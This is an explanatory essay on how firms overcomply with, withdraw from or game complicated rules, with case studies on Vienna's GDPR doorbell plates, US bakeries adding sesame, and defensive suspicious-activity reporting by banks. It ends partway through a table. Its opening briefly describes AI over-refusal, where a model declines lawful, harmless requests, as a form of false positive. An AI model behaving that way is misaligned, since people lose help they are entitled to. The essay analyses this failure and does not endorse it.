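# Overcompliance, Withdrawal and Over-Refusal: How Firms Change Their Behaviour to Escape Complicated Rules, and What This Means for AI

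## Why a firm might do more than a rule asks, or something else

In autumn 2018, after one tenant complained about a name on a doorbell, Vienna's municipal landlord, Wiener Wohnen, announced that it would replace every name on its doorbells with a flat number by the end of the year. It gave the European Union's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the reason. The European Commission replied that the law did not require this.

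Economists and lawyers use the term overcompliance for applying a rule's requirements to products, customers or requests that the rule does not cover. A firm (or a public landlord) can also respond to a rule in other ways. It can comply precisely, doing what the rule requires where it applies and changing nothing else. It can withdraw a product from a market or a group of customers, or never launch it there. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its AI model Claude Fable 5 from all its users. It can relabel a product, changing the description so that the rule no longer applies while the product stays much the same. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects AI developers to do this by splitting up or rebranding systems that would fall into a strict category, though the argument is conceptual and has no data behind it. Finally, the firm can ignore the rule, either because it expects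 no penalty or because it has convinced itself that the rule doesn't apply to it.

A firm's response to a rule is defensive when the firm wants to avoid blame or a penalty and does not think it is serving the rule's purpose. The response is a perverse substitution when it satisfies the rule but works against the rule's purpose, as when bakers added sesame to bread after a US law on labelling sesame. A false positive is treating something harmless or uncovered as if it were harmful or covered, and a false negative is missing something harmful or covered. An AI model that habitually declines lawful and harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, is producing false positives.

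Vienna's doorbells mattered because Wiener Wohnen manages about 220,000 flats, according to socialhousing.wien's *Service Hotline of Wiener Wohnen*. Two German regulators disagreed about whether the GDPR covered doorbell name plates, but agreed that landlords didn't have to remove them all. In Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht's *Klingelschild und Datenschutz* (2018), Bavaria's data protection authority reasoned that the GDPR applies to automated processing and to data in a filing system, and that putting up a name plate is neither. Even if the GDPR did apply, the landlord could nearly always rely on "legitimate interests", one of the grounds on which it allows the use of personal data without consent. A day later, the commissioner in neighbouring Thuringia took a different view in TLfDI's *Klingelschilder* (2018), which holds that the GDPR does apply because the landlord usually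 takes the names from its own files. The plates could still stay if the landlord had the tenant's consent, a clause in the lease or some other legal ground. The European Commission's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), a factsheet of myths and corrections, includes the doorbell story.

The decision came from a department of the city of Vienna. *Namensschilder bei Gegensprechanlage in Wohnhausanlagen*, from the Austrian property association ÖVI, noted that apparently nobody had asked Austria's data protection authority for a ruling. People were talking about fines of €20 million, though the head of the Bavarian authority called these legally out of the question. ÖVI's longer guide, *FAQs zum Thema „Namensschilder bei Klingelanlagen und Datenschutz"*, told landlords that they had no duty to act, but that anyone who wanted to leave no room for a challenge could copy Vienna. This defensive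 advice makes sense for a landlord, because number plates cost less than a dispute over privacy law.

### The choice as a comparison of costs

A hypothetical firm sells 1,000 items, and a new rule covers 50 of them. Sorting the items carefully costs $300 each, including the cost of treating the covered items it finds, and still misses one covered item. Each missed item carries a 30% chance of a $1 million penalty, so sorting costs $300,000 plus $300,000 in expected penalties, or $600,000 in all. Treating every item as covered costs $400 each, or $400,000, and avoids missing any. Withdrawing all 1,000 items loses $500 each, or $500,000. Ignoring the rule leads to $15 million in expected penalties on the 50 covered items.

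The firm treats everything as covered by the rule. It accepts 950 false positives to avoid a single false negative, and this saves it $200,000.

Now change one number at a time.

| | Original numbers | Penalty of $200,000 | $300 charge per item treated needlessly | Penalty chance of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort carefully | $600,000 | **$360,000** | $600,000 | $305,000 |
| Treat everything as covered | **$400,000** | $400,000 | $685,000 | $400,000 |
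| Withdraw | $500,000 | $500,000 | **$500,000** | $500,000 |
| Ignore the rule | $15,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $15,000,000 | **$250,000** |

With a penalty of $200,000, careful sorting is the cheapest option. Above about $333,000, blanket treatment is cheapest. In the third column, the penalty is back at its original level, but the regulator also charges the firm $300 for each of the 950 items it treats unnecessarily. This raises the cost of blanket treatment to $685,000. The firm then withdraws rather than going back to sorting, because sorting still carries the same $300,000 of expected penalties. Even a charge of about $105 an item would be enough to make it withdraw.

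The last column shows the opposite failure. If enforcement is so weak that a missed item has only a one-in-200 chance of drawing the penalty, the firm does best by doing nothing. The table leaves out relabelling, but if new descriptions cost $100 an item and the regulator accepts them, relabelling is the best option in every column.

Anything that makes an honest sorting mistake cheap would lead the firm to comply precisely. One example is a safe harbour, a course of action that the law guarantees it will not punish. If the law promised no penalty to a firm that sorted with proper care, sorting would cost $300,000 and be the firm's best option under the original numbers. The law would then have to define "proper care", though, and firms may not trust a vague safe harbour.

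The example leaves out the firm's uncertainty and its customers' losses. A real firm seldom knows that the chance of a penalty is 30%. It has a lawyer's guess and perhaps a newspaper story about a €20 million penalty. The table also counts only the firm's own money, so any loss to customers when 950 harmless items carry warnings or are withdrawn from sale affects the firm's decision only as far as it reduces sales.

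### When the standard itself is blurred

In the example the rule is clear and only the sorting is hard. Many rules are themselves vague, using terms like "reasonable" care or "substantial" risk, so a firm learns where the line was only after a court rules. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) worked out how a profit-seeking firm responds to such rules. Later scholars usually cite the published article on the question, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

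Their example is a railroad whose trains throw sparks that can set fire to neighbouring fields. The railroad raises the level of risk, *x*, by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters. It gains B(*x*), while the neighbours bear an expected loss L(*x*). The best level for everyone together, *x\**, is where a little more risk would gain the railroad exactly as much as it would cost the neighbours, or B′(*x\**) = L′(*x\**). The law sets a maximum risk, and the railroad pays all of L(*x*) if it exceeds that maximum and nothing otherwise. If the maximum is *x\** and everybody knows it, the railroad chooses *x\** exactly.

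Suppose instead that the railroad knows only the odds. Write F(*x*) for the probability that the permitted level turns out to be lower than *x*, in which case the railroad is liable. Its expected profit is now B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*). At the best level *x\**, the effect on profit of taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(*x\**)] · L′(*x\**) − F′(*x\**) · L(*x\**)

If this is positive, the railroad takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much. The first term arises because the railroad may escape liability altogether, so it expects to pay for less than the full harm it causes. The second arises because extra care, besides any effect it has on preventing fires, lowers the railroad's chance of having to pay anything when a fire happens. This benefits only the railroad, since it shifts the cost of the fire onto the neighbours.

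An invented example shows how large the second effect can be. A fire costs $1 million, and the best level of risk is a 10% chance of fire, where cutting the risk by another percentage point would cost the railroad about $10,000 and save the neighbours the same amount. Courts are erratic but unbiased, so the level of risk they permit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8% to 12%. At a 10% risk, the railroad has a 50% chance of being held liable if there is a fire, and it expects to pay $50,000. At 9%, its chance of liability falls to 25% and its expected payment to $22,500. Spending $10,000 on care saves it $27,500, so it overcomplies. If instead few victims sue, and the railroad faces a 20% chance of paying for a fire however careful it is, the same $10,000 of care saves it only $2,000, so it undercomplies.

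So errors that fall evenly on both sides of the right answer need not cancel out, contrary to what some earlier writers assumed. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion, which their basic model leaves out, pushes firms further towards overcompliance.

Uncertainty can lead to too much care when a railroad that barely violates the standard must pay for all the harm, because a small improvement that brings it into compliance then saves it a lot of money. If it had to pay only for the harm beyond what the standard permitted, the second term would disappear and uncertainty could lead only to too little care. Fixed penalties can create the same jump in liability, and the $1 million for one overlooked item in the example above is an extreme case. This matters for the usual advice on penalties, which is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, so that a firm with a one-in-four chance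 of paying would pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that when violators already pay for the full harm, the right multiplier is always smaller than that and sometimes less than one. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) similarly found that the usual formula generally gives the wrong answer under two of the penalty schemes he compared.

Lawmakers can also change the stated standard. In the model, relaxing it always makes an overcomplying firm do less, though the firm's behaviour changes by less than the standard does. Tightening it for a firm that does too little usually helps, but can make matters worse if the probability of a very lenient court falls steeply.

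Later writers have mostly questioned the pessimistic reading of the mathematics rather than the mathematics itself. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, point out that a sharp line makes firms with very different costs bunch at the same level of care, which is too much for some and too little for others. A vaguer line lets them spread out, with those for whom care is expensive taking less of it. Firms also guess at what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances, so those that find care cheap tend to believe that the law demands more. Both effects are gains where firms can vary how much care they take. They seem less reassuring where the question is whether a rule covers a product at all, because the firm's cheapest option may then be to avoid the question.

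Uncertainty may also hurt firms without changing their behaviour much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov consider regulators who pursue the worst violations first. A firm found to have complied gets no reward for complying by a wide margin, while a firm found in violation pays more the further it strayed. More uncertainty then leaves the firm worse off, but the firm may comply only slightly more, or slightly less. A trade association's complaint that a rule is vague can therefore be sincere and still be poor evidence that firms have changed their behaviour.

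*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) addresses withdrawal from the market, which these models largely leave out. When courts make mistakes, the outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain, and that risk discourages firms from entering a market or trying something new. If society gains more from the new activity than the firm does, it can be worthwhile to set safety standards in advance and, in some situations, to exempt firms that meet them from liability entirely, which is the economic case for a safe harbour.

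A rule can backfire even when there is no uncertainty. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, say for medicine. They share the revenue, and each pays for its own safety work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with no rule the developer would bring safety up to 4 and the specialist would add 6, making 10. A regulator now requires the specialist alone to reach 9. The developer can then drop its own safety work to zero, because the specialist must reach 9 regardless, and the product ends up less safe than before. In the model, suitable minimums for both firms avoid this. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how actual developers behave, but it shows why a rule's effect may depend on which firm has to obey it.

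### Three tests

Calling a response overcompliance involves claims about what the law requires, what caused the response and what harm it does. People often make these claims together, but it is better to test each one separately.

The first test is whether the response went beyond what the law required. Applying it means reading the rule as it stood when the firm acted, and regulators sometimes read the same words differently, as they did in Bavaria and Thuringia. Vienna's plan still clearly went beyond the law, because neither reading required removing everyone's name. The Bavarian authority did say that a tenant hiding from a stalker is a different case. A firm may also turn out to have done less than the law required, which is still evidence about how firms respond to complicated rules.

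A rule may not have caused the response that followed it. A firm that wants to drop an unprofitable product has good reason to blame a regulation. The best evidence compares firms under the rule with similar firms outside it, before and after the rule took effect. A company's own explanation is much weaker evidence, and timing alone is weaker than it looks. In the doorbell case, the public explanation and the timing both point to the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018. Yet ÖVI observed that the conditions for displaying names had hardly changed from the older Austrian law. If so, the publicity around the GDPR and the size of its fines explain more than its text does, and a clearer text might not have helped much.

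The third test is whether the response harmed the people whom lawmakers meant to protect, in this case the tenants whose data the GDPR covers. The tenant who complained got what they wanted. Others, ÖVI pointed out, want their names on display, and an ambulance crew may need to find a flat whose number a panicking caller forgot to give. These harms are plausible, but nobody counted them, and Wiener Wohnen's announcement of a plan is weaker evidence than a count of the plates removed. Doing more than a rule asks can also be harmless, or even welcome, when the extra protection costs little and nobody loses anything by it.

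This last test needs particular care with withdrawal, which may be exactly what lawmakers wanted. Some rules exist to drive a product off the market. Others make a firm pay for the harm it does, and a product that cannot earn enough to cover that cost probably should be withdrawn. In the railroad example, Calfee and Craswell note that if the law can control spark arresters but not the number of trains, it may be worth requiring more spark prevention than would otherwise be sensible, because the expense leads the railroad to run fewer trains. A railroad director would call that overregulation, and the farmers next to the line would disagree.

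In the invented firm's case, withdrawal takes 1,000 items off sale. Lawmakers may be glad to see the 50 covered items go, or may have wanted them to stay on sale in a safer form. The text of the rule and the debates around it often show which. Withdrawing the other 950 is harder to defend, since the rule didn't cover them. If the product returns unchanged once a regulator has explained the rule, the firm was probably waiting for an answer, and its customers went without the product in the meantime for no gain in safety.

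## Sesame added to bread after a US labelling law

Since 1 January 2023, American food manufacturers have had to name sesame on the label as a major allergen, as a 2004 law already required for milk, eggs, fish, shellfish, tree nuts, peanuts, wheat and soybeans. The Food Allergy Safety, Treatment, Education, and Research (FASTER) Act added sesame to the list. According to Food Fix's 2023 food policy newsletter *The great sesame debacle*, the Senate passed the act unanimously in 2021 and the House by 415 votes to 11. Before the act, manufacturers could legally list sesame only as "spices" or "tahini", so families with an allergic child often had to guess whether a product contained it.

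Weeks before the law took effect, restaurants and bakeries were adding sesame flour to bread that had never contained it. *New label law has unintended effect*, a December 2022 Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times, named Olive Garden, Wendy's and Chick-fil-A among them.

### Why a bakery would add an allergen

If a packaged food has sesame as an ingredient, the word "sesame" must appear in the ingredient list or in a "contains" statement beside it. Daily Intake, a food law blog, points out that labels don't have to mention sesame that got in by accident. Accidental sesame instead comes under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules on good manufacturing practice, which require a factory to keep major allergens out of foods that don't declare them. Once sesame became a major allergen, a plain loaf with traces of it could lead to a recall.

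Sesame is hard to keep out because the seeds are small and light, fall off the tops of buns, and lodge in hard-to-reach parts of the machinery. One industry consultant told the Associated Press that it was like asking bakers to "go to the beach and remove all the sand". In a May 2023 letter to Congress, quoted by Manufacturing Dive, the American Bakers Association wrote that some members had used state-of-the-art methods and still found traces. Pan-O-Gold, which supplies schools and shops across the Midwest, told a parent that its equipment and bakeries were not set up for that kind of cleaning at all. Food Fix, however, found it unclear why sesame should be fundamentally harder to control than the other eight allergens.

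A bakery that cannot rule out traces of sesame can choose to print "may contain sesame", but the FDA does not accept such warnings, known as precautionary allergen labels, as a substitute for keeping the allergen out. Michigan Public's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed*, an NPR report from 2023, cites Eric Dell, the head of the bakers' association, who wrote that the FDA typically expects a recall over traces even when the packet carries the warning. The bakery also cannot list sesame as an ingredient just to be safe, because the FDA allows an ingredient on the list only if it is in the recipe.

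A bakery can solve its problem by adding a little sesame flour to the dough and declaring it. The label is then accurate, and stray seeds in that loaf no longer matter legally. Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, call this a safe harbour. It protects any bakery that adds the allergen and declares it, regardless of how carefully the bakery sorts its ingredients or cleans.

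Kalaitzandonakes and her colleagues, agricultural economists at the University of Illinois, set out three options for a firm that makes products with and without an allergen:

- **Remove it everywhere.** The sandwich chain Jimmy John's took sesame out of its wheat bread, which made its whole menu sesame-free. Allergic customers gain, and the firm no longer has anything to clean away, but a bakery that does this gives up seeded buns and bagels.
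- **Keep production separate.** This means separate lines or buildings, or thorough cleaning between runs, along with staff training. McDonald's sells both seeded and plain buns, and it told the Washington Post that its suppliers would follow the cleaning protocols and keep the plain ones sesame-free. This is the response lawmakers had in mind. It costs the most, and a single mistake can still mean a recall.
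- **Add it everywhere and declare it.** Olive Garden's suppliers put in less than 2% sesame flour, which hardly changes the taste or look of a breadstick. The cost is the custom of people who can't eat sesame.

That last cost is small for the bakery. Estimates of the share of Americans allergic to sesame range from 0.23%, the figure Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues use, to about 0.5%, based on NPR's figure of 1.6 million people. Even if every affected household stopped buying, a bakery that put sesame in everything would lose little more than 1% of its customers, assuming two or three people per household.

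Dell defended the practice in the association's letter, writing that "consumer safety, not cost savings" drove the decision, according to Allergic Living's *FDA Criticized for Response to Bakers Adding Sesame Allergen* (2023). The argument has some merit, because someone who reads every label is safer with a declared ingredient than with an undeclared trace that varies from loaf to loaf. But a customer who has eaten the same bun for years and doesn't check the label again now gets a dose of sesame every time instead of an occasional trace. McDonald's could also avoid adding sesame under the same law, even though it sells seeded buns. A buyer that large can probably spread the cost of separate lines over far more buns than a regional bakery can, so cost must be at least part of the explanation.

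### Counting the changes

News reports named brands but could not show how common the practice was. Kalaitzandonakes and her colleagues counted the changes using the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) Global Branded Food Products Database. It holds ingredient lists for branded and store-brand foods that make up about 85% of US food and drink sales. When a firm changes a recipe and logs the update, the product keeps its barcode number and the new version gets a new identifier and date, so researchers can compare successive versions of the same loaf.

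The database has more than 50,000 products whose ingredients include sesame. The economists studied those sold in the US that listed sesame seeds, oil or flour in at least one version, up to October 2024. They counted an addition when sesame was missing from an earlier version and present in a later one, and a removal when the reverse happened. Over 95% of the products had sesame in every version. The rest had 240 additions and 182 removals. The counts in brackets below are calculated from the economists' percentages.

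| | Additions | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 240 | 182 |
| Logged in 2023 | 59% (about 142) | 50% (91) |
| Bread and buns | 69% (about 166) | 30% (about 55) |
| All other foods | 31% (about 74) | 70% (about 127) |
| Sesame seeds | 66% (about 158) | 80% (about 146) |
| Sesame oil | 13% (about 31) | 19% (about 35) |
| Sesame flour | 20% (about 48) | 1% (about 2) |

Firms added sesame to bread and buns three times as often as they removed it, but in other products they removed it more often than they added it. The imbalance was largest for sesame flour, which 48 products gained and only two lost. Routine recipe changes could partly explain the seed counts, 158 additions and 146 removals, but they are a much less likely explanation for the flour counts.

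The 95% figure can mislead, though, because it describes foods that contained sesame all along, such as sesame crackers, whose makers had little reason to change anything. The researchers left out every product that never contained sesame, so their data cannot show what share of plain breads had sesame added. Calculating that share would require the number of plain breads on sale before the law, which the study doesn't give.

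Recalls rose as well. From January 2012 to September 2024 the FDA recorded 115 sesame recalls at 55 firms, and 46% of them came in 2023. That year 26 firms recalled products over sesame, and 14 did in the first nine months of 2024. The rise may reflect the law, which had just made undeclared sesame a labelling violation across the country, rather than worse contamination. But it shows that bakers had reason to fear recalls. Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues report that bread, buns and similar baked goods made up 34% of the recalls.

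The design has other limits. The law took effect nationwide on one day, so there is no comparison group of similar American bakeries outside it. A change shows up only if the database holds at least two versions of a product, which the economists say may hide changes in the early years, particularly 2017. Some of the concentration of changes in 2023 could come from that. The study also counts changes to labels, not recipes. A product that had always contained sesame under the name "spices" might look like an addition when the firm began to name it, and a product would look the same if the firm listed sesame without putting any in.

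Still, the case that the law caused the additions is fairly strong. Most came in the year it took effect and in the foods where cross-contact is hardest to prevent. The economists found only a modest response to a 2019 Illinois law requiring sesame labels, and a bigger one to the federal rule. Several firms also gave the reason themselves. Olive Garden cited possible cross-contamination at the bakery, and United States Bakery, which makes Franz bread, told customers in March 2022 that it would add sesame flour to all its burger and hot dog buns and rolls. Such explanations are weak evidence on their own, but the incentive these companies described follows from the rules.

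### A few hundred products, and an empty bread shelf

Food Fix wrote that companies had added sesame "en masse". The study's 240 additions in about seven years are few compared with all American packaged food, but it counts products, so a national brand of hamburger bun is one entry however many packets it sells. Many of the 240 were major brands or store brands. In the Washington Post article *New food safety law endangers kids with sesame allergies, parents say*, Weese (2023) found sesame on the labels or allergen menus of some or all of the previously plain breads and buns from Walmart, Target, Kroger, Wegmans, Wonder, Sara Lee, Ball Park and Nature's Own, among others. The database also leaves out most restaurant food, and several of the best-known cases were restaurants.

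The effect on a family with an allergic child depends on how many safe loaves remain in the shops they can reach. A Michigan mother told Weese that the store-brand buns her son used to eat from Kroger, Walmart and Target all now listed sesame, and that finding bread had become "almost impossible". A student in North Carolina who had no car and ate in her college dining hall found "contains sesame" signs on nearly everything. If a town gets its plain buns from half a dozen large suppliers, it can lose every safe option when those companies all add sesame.

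Weese also describes two young children who fell ill after eating familiar foods whose labels had changed, a Wendy's cheeseburger and white bread. These are parents' accounts, and nobody appears to have counted such reactions. The danger is still plausible, because sesame flour is invisible in bread and children often eat at schools and camps, away from the packaging.

Adding sesame left people with the allergy fewer foods they could eat, which makes it a perverse substitution. The Act also did some of what Congress wanted. Families can now see sesame on labels that used to list it only as "spices", and 182 products no longer contain it.

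### The FDA's answer

The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that first petitioned for sesame labels in 2014, petitioned the FDA again in early 2023. In *FDA urged to prohibit food companies from intentionally adding an allergen, sesame*, the group argued that food safety rules require firms to identify and reduce risks, and that adding the allergen does the opposite. CSPI warned that if the FDA tolerated this for sesame, a firm could add peanuts or milk instead of cleaning its production lines.

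In May 2023 the FDA released a draft guide to its enforcement policy on allergens, which did not address firms deliberately adding sesame. Eight members of Congress wrote to the bakers' association that month to condemn the practice. In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, FDA commissioner Califf (2023) acknowledged that adding and declaring sesame kept firms "in compliance with our law", but wrote that the agency did not support the outcome. He also noted that some manufacturers had set aside facilities or equipment for sesame-free products.

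The FDA then denied CSPI's petition. *Bimbo Bakeries Defends Practice of Intentionally Adding, Falsely Listing Sesame as Ingredient* (Henderson, 2024) summarises the agency's position: it cannot stop a company from adding an allergen, but it can stop a company from listing one that isn't there. A ban would also be awkward to enforce, because sesame is a lawful ingredient and inspectors would have to distinguish bakers who add it for flavour from those who add it for legal protection.

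In September 2023 the FDA published guidance for factories on avoiding allergen cross-contact. In June 2024 it sent a warning letter to Bimbo Bakeries, one of the country's largest bread makers. Bimbo replied that it could not control traces of sesame in some of its plants, so it added sesame to everything baked on a line that also made sesame products. Its Phoenix plant used no sesame on the bread line. But four of the breads made there were also made at plants that did, and Bimbo wanted one national label, so the Phoenix loaves listed sesame without containing any.

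The FDA can therefore act against bakeries that list sesame without adding it, which is the less dangerous version of the practice. Either label gives allergic shoppers reason to avoid the bread, but a child who eats the Phoenix loaf by mistake gets no added sesame. The FDA prohibits listing absent ingredients because ingredient lists would soon be useless if they included things the food doesn't contain. But a bakery in Phoenix can now make its national label truthful by adding sesame flour.

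Adding sesame also creates a recall risk. *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (FDA, 2026) announced a recall in seven western states on 22 October 2026. The rolls came from United States Bakery, which had announced four years earlier that it was adding sesame flour. The packaging omitted the flour from both the ingredient list and the allergen statement. Nobody reported an illness. If the bakery had not added the flour, a faulty label could at worst have concealed a trace of sesame.

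### Peanut flour, and the countries where this did not happen

"There was no hint that this would happen," Senator Chris Murphy, a co-sponsor of the Act, told the Washington Post. He said that companies had not done it with the first eight allergens and that it wasn't happening in other countries that label sesame.

He was wrong about the first. In 2016 Kellogg's added traces of peanut flour to some cookies and crackers, and parents protested. Food Allergy Research & Education (FARE), an allergy charity that lobbied for the FASTER Act, says Hostess and Pearson's had done the same (FARE, 2023). An even earlier warning came after the 2004 law, when the FDA surveyed 59 food manufacturers. The resulting 2007 report suggested that allergen labels would appear more often on products with "intentionally added allergen-containing ingredients". The scale was new in 2023. A FARE official told Food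 Fix that in more than 25 years he had never seen a whole industry sector choose to add an allergen.

Murphy's second reason may well be right, but there is little evidence for it. Canada, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand all required sesame labels years before the US did, and Food Fix knew of no similar trouble in Canada or the EU. Nobody seems to have repeated the American count with a foreign database, so the practice could have gone unnoticed there on a smaller scale.

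The best available explanation is that bakers add sesame because they cannot rule out traces of it. According to NPR, the Australian food industry uses population thresholds. Researchers give allergic volunteers increasing doses of a food to find the smallest amount that sets off a reaction in each, and the most sensitive people determine the low end of the range. If a regulator accepted such a threshold, a bakery with a few stray seeds could show that its plain loaf stayed below the limit and sell it unchanged. Dell told Congress that bakers would probably not need to add sesame if the FDA set thresholds. FARE first called the request for thresholds a dodge, but one of its officials later told NPR that thresholds could end the practice of adding sesame.

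Thresholds have drawbacks. Some people react to very small amounts, and Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues note that meeting a threshold can be expensive, as research on limits for genetically modified ingredients found. The explanation is also only partial, because the evidence for it comes from Australia, not from Canada or the EU. Differences in how readily regulators demand recalls, or in how often customers sue, might matter as much. Testing this would require comparing what happens to a bakery in each place when an inspector finds sesame in a loaf labelled "may contain".

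## Banks that report too much and close accounts

Like the bakers who could not rule out stray sesame seeds, American banks can never be certain that a payment isn't money laundering, which means moving money to hide its criminal origin. The easiest way for a bank to protect itself is to report the payment to the government. A needless report makes more work for the investigators who have to pick out the useful ones, and it puts a customer's name in a government database without the customer's knowledge.

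### What banks must report

A suspicious activity report is a confidential form that a financial firm sends to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN shares the information with police forces, tax investigators and other agencies. Banks have filed these reports since 1996, and casinos, money-transfer firms, securities brokers, mutual funds, insurers and some lenders now file them too. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a firm must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the firm "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that it meets one of several criteria, such as that the customer designed it to evade another reporting rule. The firm normally has 30 days to file.

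The main rule that customers try to evade requires banks to file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Banks must file it whether or not the cash seems suspicious. Launderers know the threshold, so they split large sums into deposits of about $9,000, a crime called structuring. But a restaurant owner who takes in about $9,000 in cash on a good weekend makes the same deposits honestly.

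According to the economist Előd Takáts in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), lawmakers left "suspicious" undefined on purpose, so that launderers could not plan around a definition and banks would have to keep learning how laundering works. But this also means that banks don't know exactly what counts as suspicious.

Banks are punished only for reporting too little or too late. In *SARs Report for 2024* (Simons, 2025), Jim Richards, who used to run the financial crime department at Wells Fargo, points out that every firm punished over these reports had either failed to file or filed late. He had never heard of a penalty for filing too many. This has practical reasons. If the police uncover a laundering scheme, they can look up whether the bank reported it, but a customer who is reported needlessly doesn't know to complain, because the bank is not allowed to tell them. A regulator would also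 find it hard to prove that a report was needless, since the bank's suspicion may have rested on a teller's impression that nobody can reconstruct two years later. Federal law also protects banks from customers' lawsuits over the reports they file.

When a bank reports a transaction mainly to avoid being accused of missing something, people in the industry call it defensive filing.

### The boy who cried wolf

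Takáts built a model with one bank, one government and one transfer to show how defensive filing could ruin a reporting system.

1. The transfer has a probability α of being money laundering. This is the prior, the odds before anyone looks at the transfer.
2. The bank can monitor the transfer, at a cost *m*. If it does, it gets a signal, which is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right with probability δ, whether the transfer is legal or not.
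3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost *c*. A report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only that the bank filed one.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate, and can investigate reported transfers harder than unreported ones.
5. If the government prosecutes the transfer as laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine *F*.

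After seeing the signal, the bank revises its estimate of the odds using Bayes' rule. The probability that a transfer is laundering is

β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ) after a high signal, and

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ) after a low one.

The top of each fraction is the chance that a transfer is laundering and gives that signal. The bottom is the chance that a transfer, legal or not, gives that signal.

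Suppose that 1% of transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. Out of 100,000 transfers, 1,000 are laundering, and the bank's system flags 900 of them, along with 9,900 of the 99,000 legal ones. Only 900 of the 10,800 flagged transfers, or 8.3%, are laundering. Among the 89,200 unflagged transfers, 100 are laundering, or 0.11%. Most flagged transfers are legal, even though the signal is fairly accurate, because there are so many more legal transfers than laundering ones.

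Now suppose each report costs the bank $50. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers an unreported laundering transfer. The bank reports a transfer if the probability that it is laundering, multiplied by the expected fine, is more than $50. It therefore reports flagged transfers when the expected fine is above $50 ÷ 0.083, or about $600, and unflagged ones when it is above about $44,600. The table shows the bank's total cost for its 100,000 transfers at three levels of the expected fine, assuming that monitoring is free, with the cheapest choice in bold.

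| | Expected fine of $500 | Expected fine of $10,000 | Expected fine of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report nothing | **$500,000** | $10,000,000 | $60,000,000 |
| Report flagged transfers | $590,000 | **$1,540,000** | $6,540,000 |
| Report everything | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | **$5,000,000** |

At $60,000 the bank reports every transfer, including the 89,200 it thinks are almost certainly fine. A reported transfer then has a 1% chance of being laundering, the same chance the government would have assumed before the bank checked any transfers. Takáts calls this crying wolf, after the fable of the boy whose false alarms led the villagers to ignore a real one.

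In his model the government then catches no more laundering than it would if banks never reported, and society is worse off because it has paid for the monitoring and the forms. The government in the model investigates transfers in proportion to the probability that they are laundering, so with these numbers it prosecutes about seven and a half times as much laundering when the bank reports only what it flags.

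In practice, monitoring costs money, which raises the lower limit. If it costs $1 a transfer, the bank will monitor and report only when the expected fine is at least $711. If it costs more than $396 a transfer, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report everything.

The limits apply to the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so a bank can start reporting too much when detection improves, even if the fine stays the same. Suppose the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering and fines the bank $3 million each time. The expected fine is $30,000, and the bank reports only flagged transfers. After a terrorist attack, the government assigns more investigators and uncovers 2%. This raises the expected fine to $60,000, so the bank reports everything. Takáts concludes that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes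 more harmful, since the government will be investigating harder anyway. The US instead raised fines through the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001.

This differs from the usual economics of punishment, in which a bigger penalty means less crime. In the model, the bank is an informant the government needs rather than a criminal, and fear of punishment makes its information worse.

### The American evidence, and what Takáts proposed

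Takáts argued that US figures from the 1990s and early 2000s fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose six-fold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering rose until 1999 and then fell, although laundering stayed at about 8% of US output, according to the estimates he used.

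He also cited 2005 testimony in which FinCEN worried that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The pattern is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Prosecutions peaked two years before the Patriot Act and three years before FinCEN started to levy these fines, so neither can explain why the decline began, though other penalties were already rising. The prosecution figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so they exclude cases where a report helped convict someone of a more serious fraud. Federal investigators also had other priorities after 2001. There was no comparison group, since every American bank faced the same change in fines.

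American banks have also never come close to reporting everything. They process billions of payments a year and file a few million reports. The realistic worry is that banks now file reports on such weak suspicion that some useful ones get lost among the rest. That is much harder to measure than the extreme case in the model.

Takáts proposed three remedies. The government could lower fines to bring them back into the useful range. It could create a safe harbour by promising not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. Or it could charge banks a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others a little less informative and the bank that files it doesn't bear that loss. The fees could be returned to the industry as a whole, so that banks would not be poorer on average but each would still have a reason to file fewer reports.

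The next table shows how the cost of a report changes the useful range, again with free monitoring.

| What a report costs the bank | It reports flagged transfers above an expected fine of | It reports everything above an expected fine of |
|---|---|---|
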